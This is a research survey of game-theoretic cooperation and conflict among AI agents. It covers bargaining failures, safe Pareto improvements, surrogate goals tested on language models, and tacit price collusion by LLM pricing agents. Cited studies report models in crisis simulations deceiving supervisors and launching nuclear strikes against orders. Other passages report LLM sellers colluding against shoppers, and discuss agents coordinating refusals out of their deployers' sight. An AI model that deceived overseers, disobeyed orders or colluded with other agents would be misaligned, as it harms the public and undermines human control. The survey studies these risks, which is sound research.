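The idea of programs that read each other's code is hard to apply to large neural networks. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that if two networks read each other, at least one must take as input a network at least as large as itself, but most successful models are far larger than their inputs. In 2023 they knew of no successful attempt to train general-purpose networks this way.

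Proving that another program will cooperate is no easier. DupocBot cooperates only with programs whose cooperation it can verify, so it defects against a cooperative program whose code is too tangled to verify. Large neural networks are an extreme case of such code. Critch and colleagues argue that agents need not use formal logic or be certain of each other. In one version, each program cooperates with probability q if it can prove that the other will cooperate with at least that probability. Two copies then both cooperate at least 2q − 1 of the time, or 90% if q is 0.95. But each program still has to prove something about the other's behaviour. Duclaux and colleagues hope that research into the internal workings of neural networks will identify features that other agents could use to do this.

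Reading a model's weights would not be enough to predict an LLM agent's behaviour, which also depends on the agent's instructions, memory and tools. If both states use the same model, each knows much about the other's agent, but either could secretly instruct its own agent to arm. That deviation is undetectable, so the theorem predicts that sharing a model will not help them cooperate. Each state would need to verify the other's whole system and confirm that the system it inspected is the one that will act.

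Agents that one company deploys to check each other may come closer to the theory's assumptions, because they may be copies of the same model with similar instructions, and no rival principal is secretly changing them. Cobben and colleagues found that copies of a model reached the best joint outcome somewhat more often than pairs of different models did, though shared habits could explain this without any reasoning about similarity. If similarity does help current models cooperate, it will probably do so first among copies inside one company, where cooperation may be unwelcome, and only later between the agents of rival states.

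## Why agents fight when a deal would serve both

Rival states that cannot verify each other's agents can still negotiate, and they have a strong reason to. Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 100 to each. If they fight, each side loses 10 and the winner takes the whole prize. If each has a 50% chance of winning, fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to each. Both therefore do better with any peaceful split that gives each more than 40.

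Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, calls these splits the bargaining range. Here A's share can be anywhere from 40 to 60. If A's chance of winning rises to 80%, the range becomes 70 to 90 but is still 20 points wide, because a fight would still destroy 20. Strength therefore affects the terms of a deal, but not whether a deal exists. This assumes that the sides can divide the prize and that neither enjoys gambling with it.

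An explanation of war must therefore show why the two sides could not find, or could not keep, a deal that both preferred, not just why fighting looked attractive to somebody. Fearon accepts three explanations. One side may have private information and a reason to misrepresent it, the sides may be unable to commit to a deal, or the prize may be impossible to divide. He finds the last less convincing.

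### When only one side knows its strength

Suppose A is either strong, with a 0.8 chance of winning, or weak, with a 0.5 chance, and only A knows which. B makes one offer, and A either accepts it or fights. Fighting is worth 80 − 10 = 70 to a strong A and 50 − 10 = 40 to a weak A. We assume A accepts an offer equal to the value of fighting.

B has two sensible offers. If it offers 70, both types accept and B keeps 30. If it offers 40, a weak A accepts and B keeps 60, but a strong A fights and B gets 20 − 10 = 10. If s is the chance that A is strong, the low offer gives B an average of

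60(1 − s) + 10s = 60 − 50s.

This is more than 30 whenever s is below 0.6. At s = 0.4, the low offer earns B 40 on average, so B makes it. Fights then occur 40% of the time and waste 20 each, an average of 8. B knowingly takes this risk because a weak A will accept much less, so fights occur even though neither side has miscalculated.

A strong A can't solve this by announcing its strength, because a weak A would gain 30 if B believed the same announcement from it. B therefore has no reason to believe the announcement from either type. Fearon gives the example of July 1914, when Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders expected some bluster from Russia whatever its real intentions, and the warning had little effect on them. Mobilising troops is more convincing because it is costly, but it can also start the war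 it was meant to prevent.

Proof of strength would work better than a claim of it. If A could prove its strength without reducing its payoff, B would offer 70 to a proven strong A and 40 to anyone else, and they would never fight. B's average payoff would rise from 40 to 48. But A would still get 70 if strong and 40 if weak, so it has no reason to make any effort to prove its strength. To give A a reason, B would have to promise it a share of the gain in advance. B could promise a proven strong A 75 and still average 46.

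A proof can also weaken the side that gives it. Suppose a strong A can prove its strength only by revealing its battle plan, which lowers its chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.6. Fighting is then worth only 50 to A, so B can offer less. Japan had this problem before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50% chance of winning if it attacked at once. Fearon points out that Japan could not explain why it was confident without revealing the plans its confidence depended on.

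### Deals that would not last

Two sides can fight even when neither has any secrets. Suppose they are dividing something worth 100, each side loses 10 by fighting, and whoever attacks first wins everything with probability 0.65. A surprise attack is then worth 65 − 10 = 55 to either side, so a peaceful split is stable only if each side gets at least 55, which is impossible because the total is only 100. Both would prefer an even split to a war that they start simultaneously, but neither can trust the other to keep to it. Repeating the interaction doesn't help if the victim of a surprise attack can't recover enough to retaliate.

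A shift in power can have the same effect. Suppose the sides must divide 100 this year and another 100 next year, and a war now would settle both years. A's chance of winning is 0.2 this year but will be 0.9 next year. For B, fighting now is worth 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150. If B waits, fighting next year will be worth 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0, so A won't need to concede anything then. Even if A gives B all 100 this year, B does better by fighting now.

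Yet a deal that gave B 155 over the two years would suit both, since A would keep 45 and can expect only 30 from war. A would have to hand over 55 next year, though, when B could no longer force it to. Fearon observes that in such cases the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept, not because it fears a later attack. A could prevent the war by reliably limiting its own growth, in this example by keeping its chance of winning next year at 0.4 or below.

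This concern applies to AI because its capabilities can change quickly and are hard to measure from outside. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that information failures and commitment problems are especially likely in a conflict between people and AI systems with broadly human abilities, partly because people can't easily understand how such systems work.

If the prize is indivisible, such as a holy site, the sides could toss a coin for it. Each would expect 50, which is better than the 40 it expects from a fight. But the loser gets nothing and can still expect 40 from fighting, so the toss settles the dispute only if both sides can commit to the result. Powell (2006) concludes that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. The sides can also make most disputes divisible by adding money or concessions on other issues.

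### Which causes would survive among advanced AI systems

Advanced AI systems might be better than states at proving claims without exposing secrets and at making promises the other side can trust. Clifton suggests in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that each side could send a copy of itself to a joint inspection. The copies would examine each other and report back only what the bargain requires. If A is strong, it could then prove its 0.8 chance of winning without revealing its battle plan. Two systems could also build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty, so that neither has to trust the other's later intentions.

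Clifton gives three reasons why this might fail. The first systems able to start a destructive conflict might not yet be able to inspect one another or design a successor. Even if they could, the work might take so long that a side that paused to do it would fall dangerously behind. And some facts may be too complex to disclose. For example, the only way to learn how willing a system is to fight might be to run a compute-heavy simulation of it in many situations.

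The first two reasons concern a transitional period, but conflict may be most likely then, so it would be a mistake to treat them as minor exceptions to a general rule that intelligence brings peace.

Preferences can also shrink the bargaining range. In the even contest above, suppose each side counts every 2 points the other loses as 1 point gained for itself. Each now needs at least 46.7 points to accept peace, so the range shrinks from 20 points to less than 7. If each valued the other's losses as much as its own gains, there would be no deal that both preferred to fighting. Clifton warns that training could produce such spite if it selects agents for doing better than their opponents, because an agent then benefits as much from hurting an opponent as from improving its own result.

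### Threats and the race to commit

The ability to make binding commitments removes some causes of conflict but adds another, as the game of Chicken between two drivers shows. The payoffs below come from *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026).

| | B dares | B swerves |
|---|---|---|
| A dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| A swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

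If A visibly locks its steering wheel, B's best reply is to swerve, because B gets 1 by swerving and −9 by crashing. A then gets 5. Each driver therefore wants to commit first, and if both lock their wheels before seeing what the other has done, they crash.

Suppose both drivers would swerve if neither could commit, and A thinks B will lock its wheel with probability r. A's average payoff is 5(1 − r) − 9r if it locks its own wheel and 3(1 − r) + r if it waits, because by waiting it can still swerve if B has locked. Locking is better if r is below 1/6. The drivers are now playing Chicken over whether to commit, with the same payoffs as before. Two drivers who would have swerved may both lock their wheels and crash because each thought the other was unlikely to lock.

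Clifton calls these incompatible commitments and argues that making commitments more credible can't eliminate them, because agents must sometimes commit before they know what others have committed to. The danger also appears in tests by Cobben and colleagues, where language models playing Chicken scenarios crashed more often when the prompt described a binding agreement.

Commitment also makes threats credible. Suppose A demands 30 from B and threatens an action that would make B lose 40 and A lose 10. If A can't commit, it has no reason to carry out the threat after B refuses, so B can safely refuse. If A can commit, an ordinary target will give up 30 to avoid losing 40.

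Now suppose 20% of targets have committed never to pay, and A can't tell which they are. A threat earns A an average of 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 10 = 22, so A makes it. But one time in five, A carries out the threat, and the two sides lose 50 between them. Their average combined loss is 10, compared with nothing when A could not commit.

Refusing to pay discourages threats only if enough targets refuse. In this example, threats remain profitable until 75% of targets refuse. If 70% refuse, A still makes threats and the average waste rises to 35. Partially improving everyone's ability to commit can therefore be worse than not improving it at all.

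### Making conflict less costly without predicting it

Sides that want to avoid a crash may still disagree about what they would give up by making a deal. In Chicken, tossing a coin to decide who dares and who swerves gives each driver an average payoff of 3. But each driver may expect to get 5 by daring while the other swerves, in which case neither would accept the toss.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for agreements that don't depend on such predictions. In their example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each leaves the decision to a representative whose judgement it trusts more than its own.

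Each country chooses whether to demand the desert and whether to have an army. If both demand it, they fight a devastating war if both have armies and no war if neither does. But an armed country can invade an unarmed one, so each country is better off with an army whatever the other does.

The countries can improve on this in four steps:

1. They rule out dominated actions. The representatives would never choose to go unarmed, so removing the unarmed options should not change how they play. Only the choice between demanding and refraining with an army remains, and it has the structure of Chicken.
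2. They give new instructions. Each representative must now choose between demanding and refraining without an army. If both demand, the representatives must treat the result as if it were as bad as war.
3. They match the two games. From the representatives' point of view, only the names of the actions have changed. Game theorists call such games isomorphic, and the representatives should play them in the same way. They will therefore both demand the desert in the new game exactly when they would have gone to war in the old one.
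4. They compare the results for the countries, outcome by outcome.

The table does this with illustrative payoffs, giving Aliceland's first.

| Representatives' choices | With armies | New game, as representatives value it | New game, as countries value it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −5, −5 | −5, −5 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
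| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Each country gains 6 if there would have been a war and loses nothing otherwise. This is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents play that leaves no principal worse off, however the agents would otherwise have played. The countries don't have to agree on how likely war was or who would have backed down.

Each country's instructions must apply only if the other country gives matching ones, since otherwise an unarmed country would face an armed one. Programs that can read each other's code could enforce this condition.

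The argument also assumes that representatives play isomorphic games in the same way. That is reasonable for ideal players but doubtful for current language models. Cobben and colleagues found that these models' choices depend heavily on the story around the payoffs. Two models might back down when the stakes are described as war but both press their demands when they are described as a harmless quarrel with a penalty attached. The improvement would then no longer be safe, because a country that would have won the desert might have to share it.

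### Deflecting threats with a surrogate goal

A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can tell his AI agent to care just as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. This threat is just as likely to succeed and costs her the same to carry out, but carrying it out doesn't harm Bob's business.

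In the earlier example, B would have lost 40 if A had carried out its threat. If A instead threatens to burn 10 of its own, it still earns 22 on average, and 20% of targets still refuse. But the average waste falls from 10 to 2, because only A's 10 is lost when a target refuses. Unlike a commitment never to give in, the surrogate goal doesn't make A worse off, so A has no reason to resist it.

Alice also has no reason to use the new threat, since both threats earn her the same amount. Bob could give her one by making his agent slightly less willing to give in to real threats. But if she ignores the surrogate and keeps making real threats, his agent will refuse some that it would otherwise have given in to.

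Alice must also believe that Bob's agent really has the surrogate goal. Bob loses nothing when she burns her money, so he would like his agent to refuse every surrogate threat. If A expects half of all targets to refuse a surrogate threat, A can expect to earn only 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 10 = 10 on average by making one, so it will go back to the real threat, which still earns 22.

Finally, the surrogate must cost the threatener as much as the real threat, including any legal risk. Suppose 60% of targets refuse, and carrying out the real threat costs A its usual 10 plus an expected fine of 20. Making the real threat would earn A an average of 0.4 × 30 − 0.6 × 30 = −6, so A doesn't make it. Burning 10 is legal, so a surrogate threat earns A an average of 0.4 × 30 − 0.6 × 10 = 6. The surrogate therefore leads A to make threats it would otherwise not have made, and B's agent will sometimes pay.

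### Who would accept the improvement

Similar incentive problems arise between countries. In the desert example, a clash of demands no longer does real harm, so each country would now prefer a representative that always makes demands. Demanding gets a country 1 instead of 0 if the other side also demands, and 2 instead of 1 if the other side refrains. The improvement is safe only if the countries choose the same representatives they would have chosen without it.

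Sauerberg and Oesterheld offer a way to preserve the principals' incentives as well as the agents'. Their players first play a token game. Each privately writes down a symbol, such as "token dare" or "token swerve", and both reveal their symbols at the same time. They agree beforehand what they will do for each combination of symbols.

For example, suppose B has a third option in Chicken, called "concede", which gives A 8 and B 0 whatever A does. B would never choose it on its own, because swerving always earns B more. But conceding raises the total to 8, and A can share the gain. If A writes "dare" and B writes "swerve", B concedes and A gives B 3 of its 8, so they get 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. If both write "dare", they choose at random between crashing and both swerving, with odds that give each −2 on average instead of −9.

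| Symbols | Original payoffs | Token game payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only A dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only B dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so in both games daring is better only if the other player dares with probability below 1/6. If the players had changed only the crash payoffs, making crashes less harmful, daring would have become more attractive. Here the payoffs are real, so the principals have no new reason to choose more aggressive agents.

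Verification is also easier, because it only requires checking afterwards whether a player's actions matched the symbols that both sides revealed. Inspecting an LLM agent to confirm that it truly regards a harmless quarrel as equivalent to war is much harder. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's earlier *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe Pareto improvements that rely on commitments that others can verify after play. But someone must still be able to punish a player that breaks its promise, and two rival states may have nobody who can.

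*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes another approach, renegotiation, which leaves the original strategies alone unless they lead to a bad result. Each player submits a program that works out what the players' default programs would do. If the result would be inefficient, such as a crash, and both programs allow renegotiation, they replace it with an outcome that is better for both players. Otherwise they keep the default result.

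A player that expects its opponent to yield can accept renegotiating after a crash, because this doesn't change the outcome in which the opponent yields. But the opponent may be less inclined to yield once it knows that a crash will lead to renegotiation. How much a player can safely offer therefore depends on how it thinks others will respond.

The players must also agree on which improvement to adopt. Aliceland would like a clash of demands to end with Aliceland getting the desert, which gives Aliceland 2 and Bobbesia 0. Bobbesia would prefer the reverse. Both results are better than war for both countries, but the countries now disagree over which to choose. If they can't settle this, they return to the original dispute, so the new disagreement is less dangerous than the original but not trivial.

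Sauerberg and Oesterheld examined this problem in randomly generated two-player games, with 50,000 games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Allowing payments made safe Pareto improvements much more common but also tended to make choosing among them harder, because players can use payments to shift gains from one to the other. Improvements that only changed the agents' instructions, as in the desert example, tended to be easier to agree on, but fewer games had any.

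In the version of Chicken without the concede option, payments alone don't help, because every outcome except a crash already has the same total of 6. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that the players can still gain by selling a bet to an outsider. The players agree that both will always swerve, whichever symbols they write. If both write "dare", each pays the outsider 12, which leaves each player with −9, as in a real crash. An outsider who thinks that each player has an independent 1/6 chance of writing "dare" expects to receive 24 × 1/36 = 2/3 and should be willing to pay up to that amount for the bet. The players split the proceeds. The outsider must have no way to influence the game, because it profits if both players write "dare".

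All these improvements are safe only for the parties considered in designing them. Suppose two retailers keep prices high by threatening a price war against anyone who undercuts. If they replaced the price war with an equally costly payment to an outsider, the threat would be just as strong, but shoppers would lose the low prices a price war brings.

### LLM agents in crises and under threat

Most crisis simulations have found that language models escalate, but they reveal little about why. In Rivera and colleagues' simulations, each AI-run nation chose from 27 preset actions over 14 simulated days. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), the escalation followed no predictable pattern. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a later study of 12 models, including Claude 3.5 and o1. Some models deceived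 their supervisors or launched nuclear strikes against orders, and stronger reasoning did not prevent this.

Those results are worrying for anyone who plans to give such models military authority, but they don't show that the models fought for any of the reasons above. A model might choose a nuclear strike because it couldn't reveal a secret or trust a promise, or because stories about crises in its training data often end in one. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to vary what each side knows and what it can commit to, then see whether the amount of fighting changes as the theory predicts. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) begins this work by testing how agents respond to structural features of a conflict and analysing their private reasoning.

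Differences between models may matter as much as the structure of the crisis. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites a tournament of repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas with nearly 32,000 decisions, in which Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this sharply reduced their payoffs. The paper also reports very similar tendencies in newer models in simulated nuclear crises.

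Oesterheld and colleagues tested a remedy by trying to give language models a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory, and threatens either to spread damaging rumours or to burn an equal amount of its own money. The researchers sampled each model's decision 20 times per scenario and measured how closely the rate at which it gave in to the second threat matched its original rate for the first.

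They compared four methods:

- a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one
- further training on examples of the desired responses
- a three-step procedure, in which the model detected a surrogate threat, translated it into the equivalent real threat and then responded to the translation
- the same procedure with extra training for the translation step

The training and the three-step procedure both worked far better than the simple prompt. In the three-step procedure, the model makes its final decision in a fresh context that contains only the translated threat, so it can't refuse on the grounds that burning money is harmless. But GPT-3.5 often refused to do the translation, and produced usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

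A surrogate goal should not affect behaviour when nobody is making a threat. An agent that cares about burning money should not, for instance, start campaigning against artists who burn banknotes. The researchers tested this with 1,216 other scenarios in which an agent could prevent money from burning. The three-step procedure changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points. The simple prompt changed them by just over 5 points when models reasoned step by step and by more than 10 when they didn't. The trained models' choices changed by about 9 points.

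The experiment used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models of that generation, and even the stronger ones needed careful instructions. In early trials, they often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. Newer models may need less help. The experiment also had no agent playing Alice, so the results can't show whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to the harmless threat. The scenarios allowed only two responses, giving in or refusing. If Bob's agent could answer negative advertisements with positive ones, it would be much less clear what the equivalent response to burning money should be.

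## Collusion without communication

A threat can work without anyone stating it. If two retailers' agents each expect undercutting to start a price war, both may keep prices high without exchanging a message. Most of the evidence on this kind of collusion comes from pricing, because researchers can calculate the competitive price and compare it with what the agents charged.

### What counts as collusion

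Collusion is cooperation that benefits the agents at others' expense and defeats the purpose of the setting. It is tacit if the agents sustain it only by responding to one another's actions, without messages or an agreement. Two states that both hold back from arming are cooperating but not colluding, because people want this restraint. Two sellers who agree on a price by message are colluding explicitly. Shoppers may pay the same price under tacit collusion, but a court would find no agreement.

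High prices alone don't prove collusion. Most of the experiments below use a simulated market from a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two sellers offer similar but not identical products that each cost 1 to make. If they charge p₁ and p₂, the first seller's sales are

100 × x₁/(x₁ + x₂ + 1), where x₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) and x₂ = e^((2 − p₂)/0.25).

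The 1 in the denominator represents the option of buying nothing. Some shoppers prefer one product to the other, so a seller that charges slightly more than its rival still keeps some customers. If each seller chooses the most profitable price given the other's, both charge 1.47, well above cost. This is the Nash equilibrium of a single round, and economists call any higher price supracompetitive. A monopolist that owned both products would charge 1.92 for each.

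Sellers may also charge prices above the competitive level because they learned badly. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) first tested five models as lone sellers. GPT-4 found the most profitable price in all three of its runs, while Claude Instant settled on a wrong price in all three. Two poor learners might both charge 1.80 only because neither has discovered that a lower price would earn more. This hurts buyers, but the sellers are not cooperating, so it isn't collusion as defined here.

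Fish and colleagues define collusion more broadly, as any supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without human design. That is reasonable if the aim is to spot harm to buyers. But the remedy depends on the cause, because a more capable agent would correct a pricing mistake and might collude more effectively.

Refusals are also hard to classify. Claude 2.1 stopped setting prices in two of its three solo runs, and in one refusal it cited the risk of taking advantage of consumers. Suppose that two firms' agents both refuse to help hide a safety defect. If each would have refused whatever the other did, they made the same decision independently. But each might refuse only because it expects the other to, since a lone refusal would just pass the job to the other agent. In that case they are cooperating, and the firms don't get what they wanted.

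Whether this second kind of refusal counts as collusion depends on whose purpose the setting is supposed to serve. If that purpose includes protecting the public, the agents have not defeated it. An overseer would still have reason to worry about agents that can disobey together, because they could use the same ability for worse ends. Open refusals are less worrying than secret ones because people can examine the agents' reasons and overrule the refusal.

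### Why a seller would keep its price high

According to the demand formula, a seller whose rival charges the monopoly price makes the most profit that round by undercutting the rival with a price of 1.66.

| | First seller's price | Second seller's price | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.29 | 22.29 |
| Both charge the monopoly price | 1.92 | 1.92 | 33.75 | 33.75 |
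| First seller undercuts | 1.66 | 1.92 | 41.17 | 20.08 |

A seller that undercuts its rival gains 7.42 for one round. If the rival punishes this by competing forever, the seller loses 11.46 in every later round. High prices can therefore last if both sellers' discount factors are at least 0.39, according to the threshold formula for repeated games.

A seller can punish only what it notices. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, add a probability ρ that the rival detects undercutting in a given round. A seller keeps its price high if its discount factor is at least

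7.42/(7.42 + 11.46ρ).

The threshold is 0.39 when detection is certain, 0.56 when ρ is one half, and 0.87 when ρ is one tenth. If the rival never notices, even a very patient seller undercuts. A seller's restraint therefore depends on how well its rival can detect undercutting, rather than on its own ability to detect it.

A seller that can't see its rival's prices may still notice a drop in its own sales. In the table, undercutting reduces the second seller's sales from about 36 units to 22. If demand is otherwise steady, the cause is obvious, but in a market with large random swings, the seller could mistake the drop for chance.

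Sellers can also collude by dividing a market so that each sells different products. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models that chose how much of several products to sell ended up doing this. Suppose two firms can each sell two products, each product's price is 20 minus the total quantity on sale, and each unit costs 2 to make. If both firms compete in both products, the price is 8 and each firm earns 72. If each firm sells only one product, and the two products are different, the price is 11 and each earns 81. An investigator who looked for firms charging matching prices for the same product would find nothing, since each product has only one seller.

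### From Q-learning to GPT-4

Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning, a method that long predates language models. A Q-learning agent keeps a table of estimates of the long-run profit from each price it could charge after each combination of last round's prices. Suppose the entry for one price is 600, and the agent charges that price and earns 33. If its discount factor is 0.95 and the best entry for the new combination of prices is 620, it calculates a new value of 33 + 0.95 × 620 = 622. If it moves its estimate 15% of the way towards the new value, the entry rises to 603.3. The agent usually charges the price with the highest entry but sometimes tries one at random.

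This procedure contains no instruction to cooperate or retaliate. Yet after enough training, pairs of these agents reached prices above the competitive level. They also appeared to punish price cuts by lowering prices, then gradually returning to the old level.

Many economists doubted that this would matter in real markets, because the agents need long and costly training and competitors can easily exploit them. When Keppo and colleagues trained similar agents, they counted training as complete only after the agents' choices had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds, which would be over 270 years of data for a firm that changes its prices daily.

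Language models don't need this training. Fish and colleagues put two GPT-4 agents in the same market for 300 rounds. Each agent received both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for the previous 100 rounds, and could leave notes for itself. The agents weren't told the demand formula or that their rival was an AI system, and they couldn't send messages.

The researchers compared two prompts, with 21 runs of each. Both told the agent to maximise long-run profit, and neither suggested collusion. The first, which we can call the profit prompt, repeated that goal and warned against actions that would undermine profitability. The second, the undercutting prompt, encouraged riskier experiments and mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually leads to more sales.

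Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. The undercutting prompt produced an average price of 1.69 over the last 50 rounds, about 15% above that level. The profit prompt produced clearly higher prices and total profits close to a monopolist's. When the researchers asked fresh agents whether undercutting usually increases sales, all 20 agents with each prompt said yes, so the difference in prices didn't come from a difference in knowledge.

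Some prices under the profit prompt exceeded the monopoly price. Skilful colluders wouldn't charge that much, because both sellers would earn more by charging less. These agents seem to have cooperated but also set some prices poorly.

When one seller used the profit prompt and the other used the undercutting prompt, both still charged prices above the competitive level, but the seller with the undercutting prompt charged less and earned more. A firm might therefore prefer the undercutting prompt if it expects its rival to use the profit prompt, even though both firms earn more if they both use the profit prompt.

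The effect also appeared among buyers. Two GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both. The higher bidder won and paid its own bid. Competition should push bids up to the item's full value. Agents told in their prompt that lower bids mean higher profits each earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value per round, compared with 0.6% for agents told that higher bids win more often.

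### Do the agents fear a price war?

The GPT-4 sellers' plans sometimes warned against starting a price war. Such statements might not affect a model's choices, so Fish and colleagues tested whether they did. They rewound each run to an early round, replaced one agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes and let it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, prices rose by 0.039 on average. When the new sentence was about undercutting instead, prices fell by 0.038. Erasing the notes can't explain both results, so the content of the plans must have affected prices.

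This is good evidence that a worry about price wars can raise prices, but it doesn't show how much of the original increase came from that worry. In runs with the undercutting prompt, the planted warning raised prices by 0.058. That is about a quarter of the 0.22 by which prices in those runs eventually exceeded the competitive price, though the two figures come from different stages of the runs. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war.

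Fish and colleagues also looked for signs of punishment in the prices. With the profit prompt, an agent's price was 0.10 lower, on average, for each 1-point drop in its rival's previous price, and part of that change carried over into later rounds. With the undercutting prompt, the average drop was only 0.02. They describe this pattern as consistent with reward and punishment.

The price response that Fish and colleagues measured is also consistent with ordinary competition. In this market, a competent seller that cares only about the current round charges 1.66 when its rival charges 1.92, and 1.47 when its rival charges 1.47. It lowers its price by about 0.42 for each 1-point drop in its rival's, which is four times the measured response.

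The measured response also looks too weak to deter undercutting. A seller that cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66 for one round would gain 7.42. If its rival reacted by the average amount and then recovered at the average rate, the undercutter would lose only about 2.6 over all later rounds. But a rival might react much more strongly to a sudden large cut than to the small changes that make up most of the data. Forcing one seller to cut its price would settle this, since a rival that then priced below its own best reply would clearly be punishing the cut.

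So the agents may have kept prices high because they expected a price war that their rivals would not have started. This still fits the definition of tacit collusion, since each agent's restraint depends on how it expects the other to respond. But it could be less stable than the textbook version, because an agent that experimented more might discover that undercutting is profitable.

### Newer models, and a weaker reproduction

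In February 2026, after two years of progress in language models, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit prompt. Prices were still above the competitive level, averaging 1.79 over the last 50 rounds, which is about 22% higher.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model, using the same market, prompts and number of runs. The profit prompt again led to significantly higher prices than the undercutting prompt. But only 76% of runs with the profit prompt ended above the competitive price, and only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the undercutting prompt, 29% of runs ended above the competitive price, and the average price was below it.

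These percentages include runs that ended even slightly above the competitive price. If two competent sellers competed but made small random errors, about half their runs would end above that price. The 76% is therefore weaker evidence of collusion than it appears, and the 29% is no evidence of it. Garra reproduces the effect of the prompt's wording more than the near-monopoly profits of the original. Garra also tests several remedies, which a later section covers.

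### When the sellers differ

Competing firms rarely use identical agents. Keppo and colleagues tested how much differences between agents matter, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The prompts gave patient agents a discount factor of 0.95 and myopic agents a discount factor of 0. Each condition had 10 runs of up to 1,000 rounds, and a run ended early if all prices stayed within 5% of one another for 100 rounds.

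| Sellers | Average price | Compared with 1.47 | Rounds to converge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two myopic | 1.47 | about 0% | 159 |
| Two patient | 1.80 | +22% | 195 |
| One patient, one myopic | 1.62 | +10% | 141 |
| One sees its rival's prices, one doesn't | 1.58 | +7% | 151 |
| One patient, one Q-learning agent that no longer learns | 1.51* | +2% | never |
| One patient, one Q-learning agent that still learns | 1.58* | +8% | never |
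| Three patient | 2.00 | +36% | 208 |
| Four patient | 1.63 | +11% | 542 |
| Five patient | 1.51* | +3% | never |
| One with 32 billion parameters, one with 14 billion | 1.78 | +21% | 458 |

\* The lowest price in the final round, averaged over runs.

The results for two myopic and two patient agents fit the theory well. Fish and colleagues found no such effect when they told GPT-4 that sooner profits are always preferable to later ones. Average prices were 1.69 with and without that instruction. The two findings are compatible because an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 also prefers profits sooner, and theory predicts a change only if the discount factor falls below the threshold.

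Theory explains the mixed pair, one patient agent and one myopic, less well. A myopic agent has no reason to avoid undercutting its rival, so theory predicts competitive prices, but prices were 10% above that level. In one run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the patient agent charged about 1.65 and the myopic one about 1.60. The myopic agent's best reply was 1.55, but charging 1.60 cost it less than 1% of its profit. An agent gets little feedback to correct a mistake that reduces profit so slightly, so some of the 10% may reflect imprecise pricing.

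When the sellers have unequal data, the result matches the theory in more detail. In one reported run, the seller that couldn't see its rival's prices settled at 1.60. Its better-informed rival detected that this price never moved and undercut it at 1.55 without being punished.

The effect of the number of sellers is harder to interpret because Keppo and colleagues compare every market with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The same demand formula gives competitive prices of about 1.37 for three sellers, 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five. Prices were about 46%, 23% and 15% above these levels, respectively. The market with five sellers was therefore less competitive than the 3% in the table suggests.

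More sellers also make undercutting more tempting. The discount factor needed to sustain the monopoly price rises from 0.39 with two sellers to 0.49 with three, 0.56 with four and 0.62 with five. But the agents' discount factor was 0.95, so each of the five still had enough reason to keep prices high. They more likely failed because they couldn't settle on a price. The stopping rule also contributed, since five prices are less likely than two to stay within 5% of one another.

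Three sellers reached a price of 2.00, exactly what a monopolist would charge for three products. That might be very successful collusion, but agents looking for an obvious price to match might also have chosen this round number whatever the demand formula was. Repeating the experiment in a different currency unit, as Fish and colleagues did in theirs, would help distinguish the two explanations.

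Agents of different sizes colluded almost as well as identical ones but took more than twice as long. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the larger model held a steady price while the smaller one experimented, and the smaller one eventually followed.

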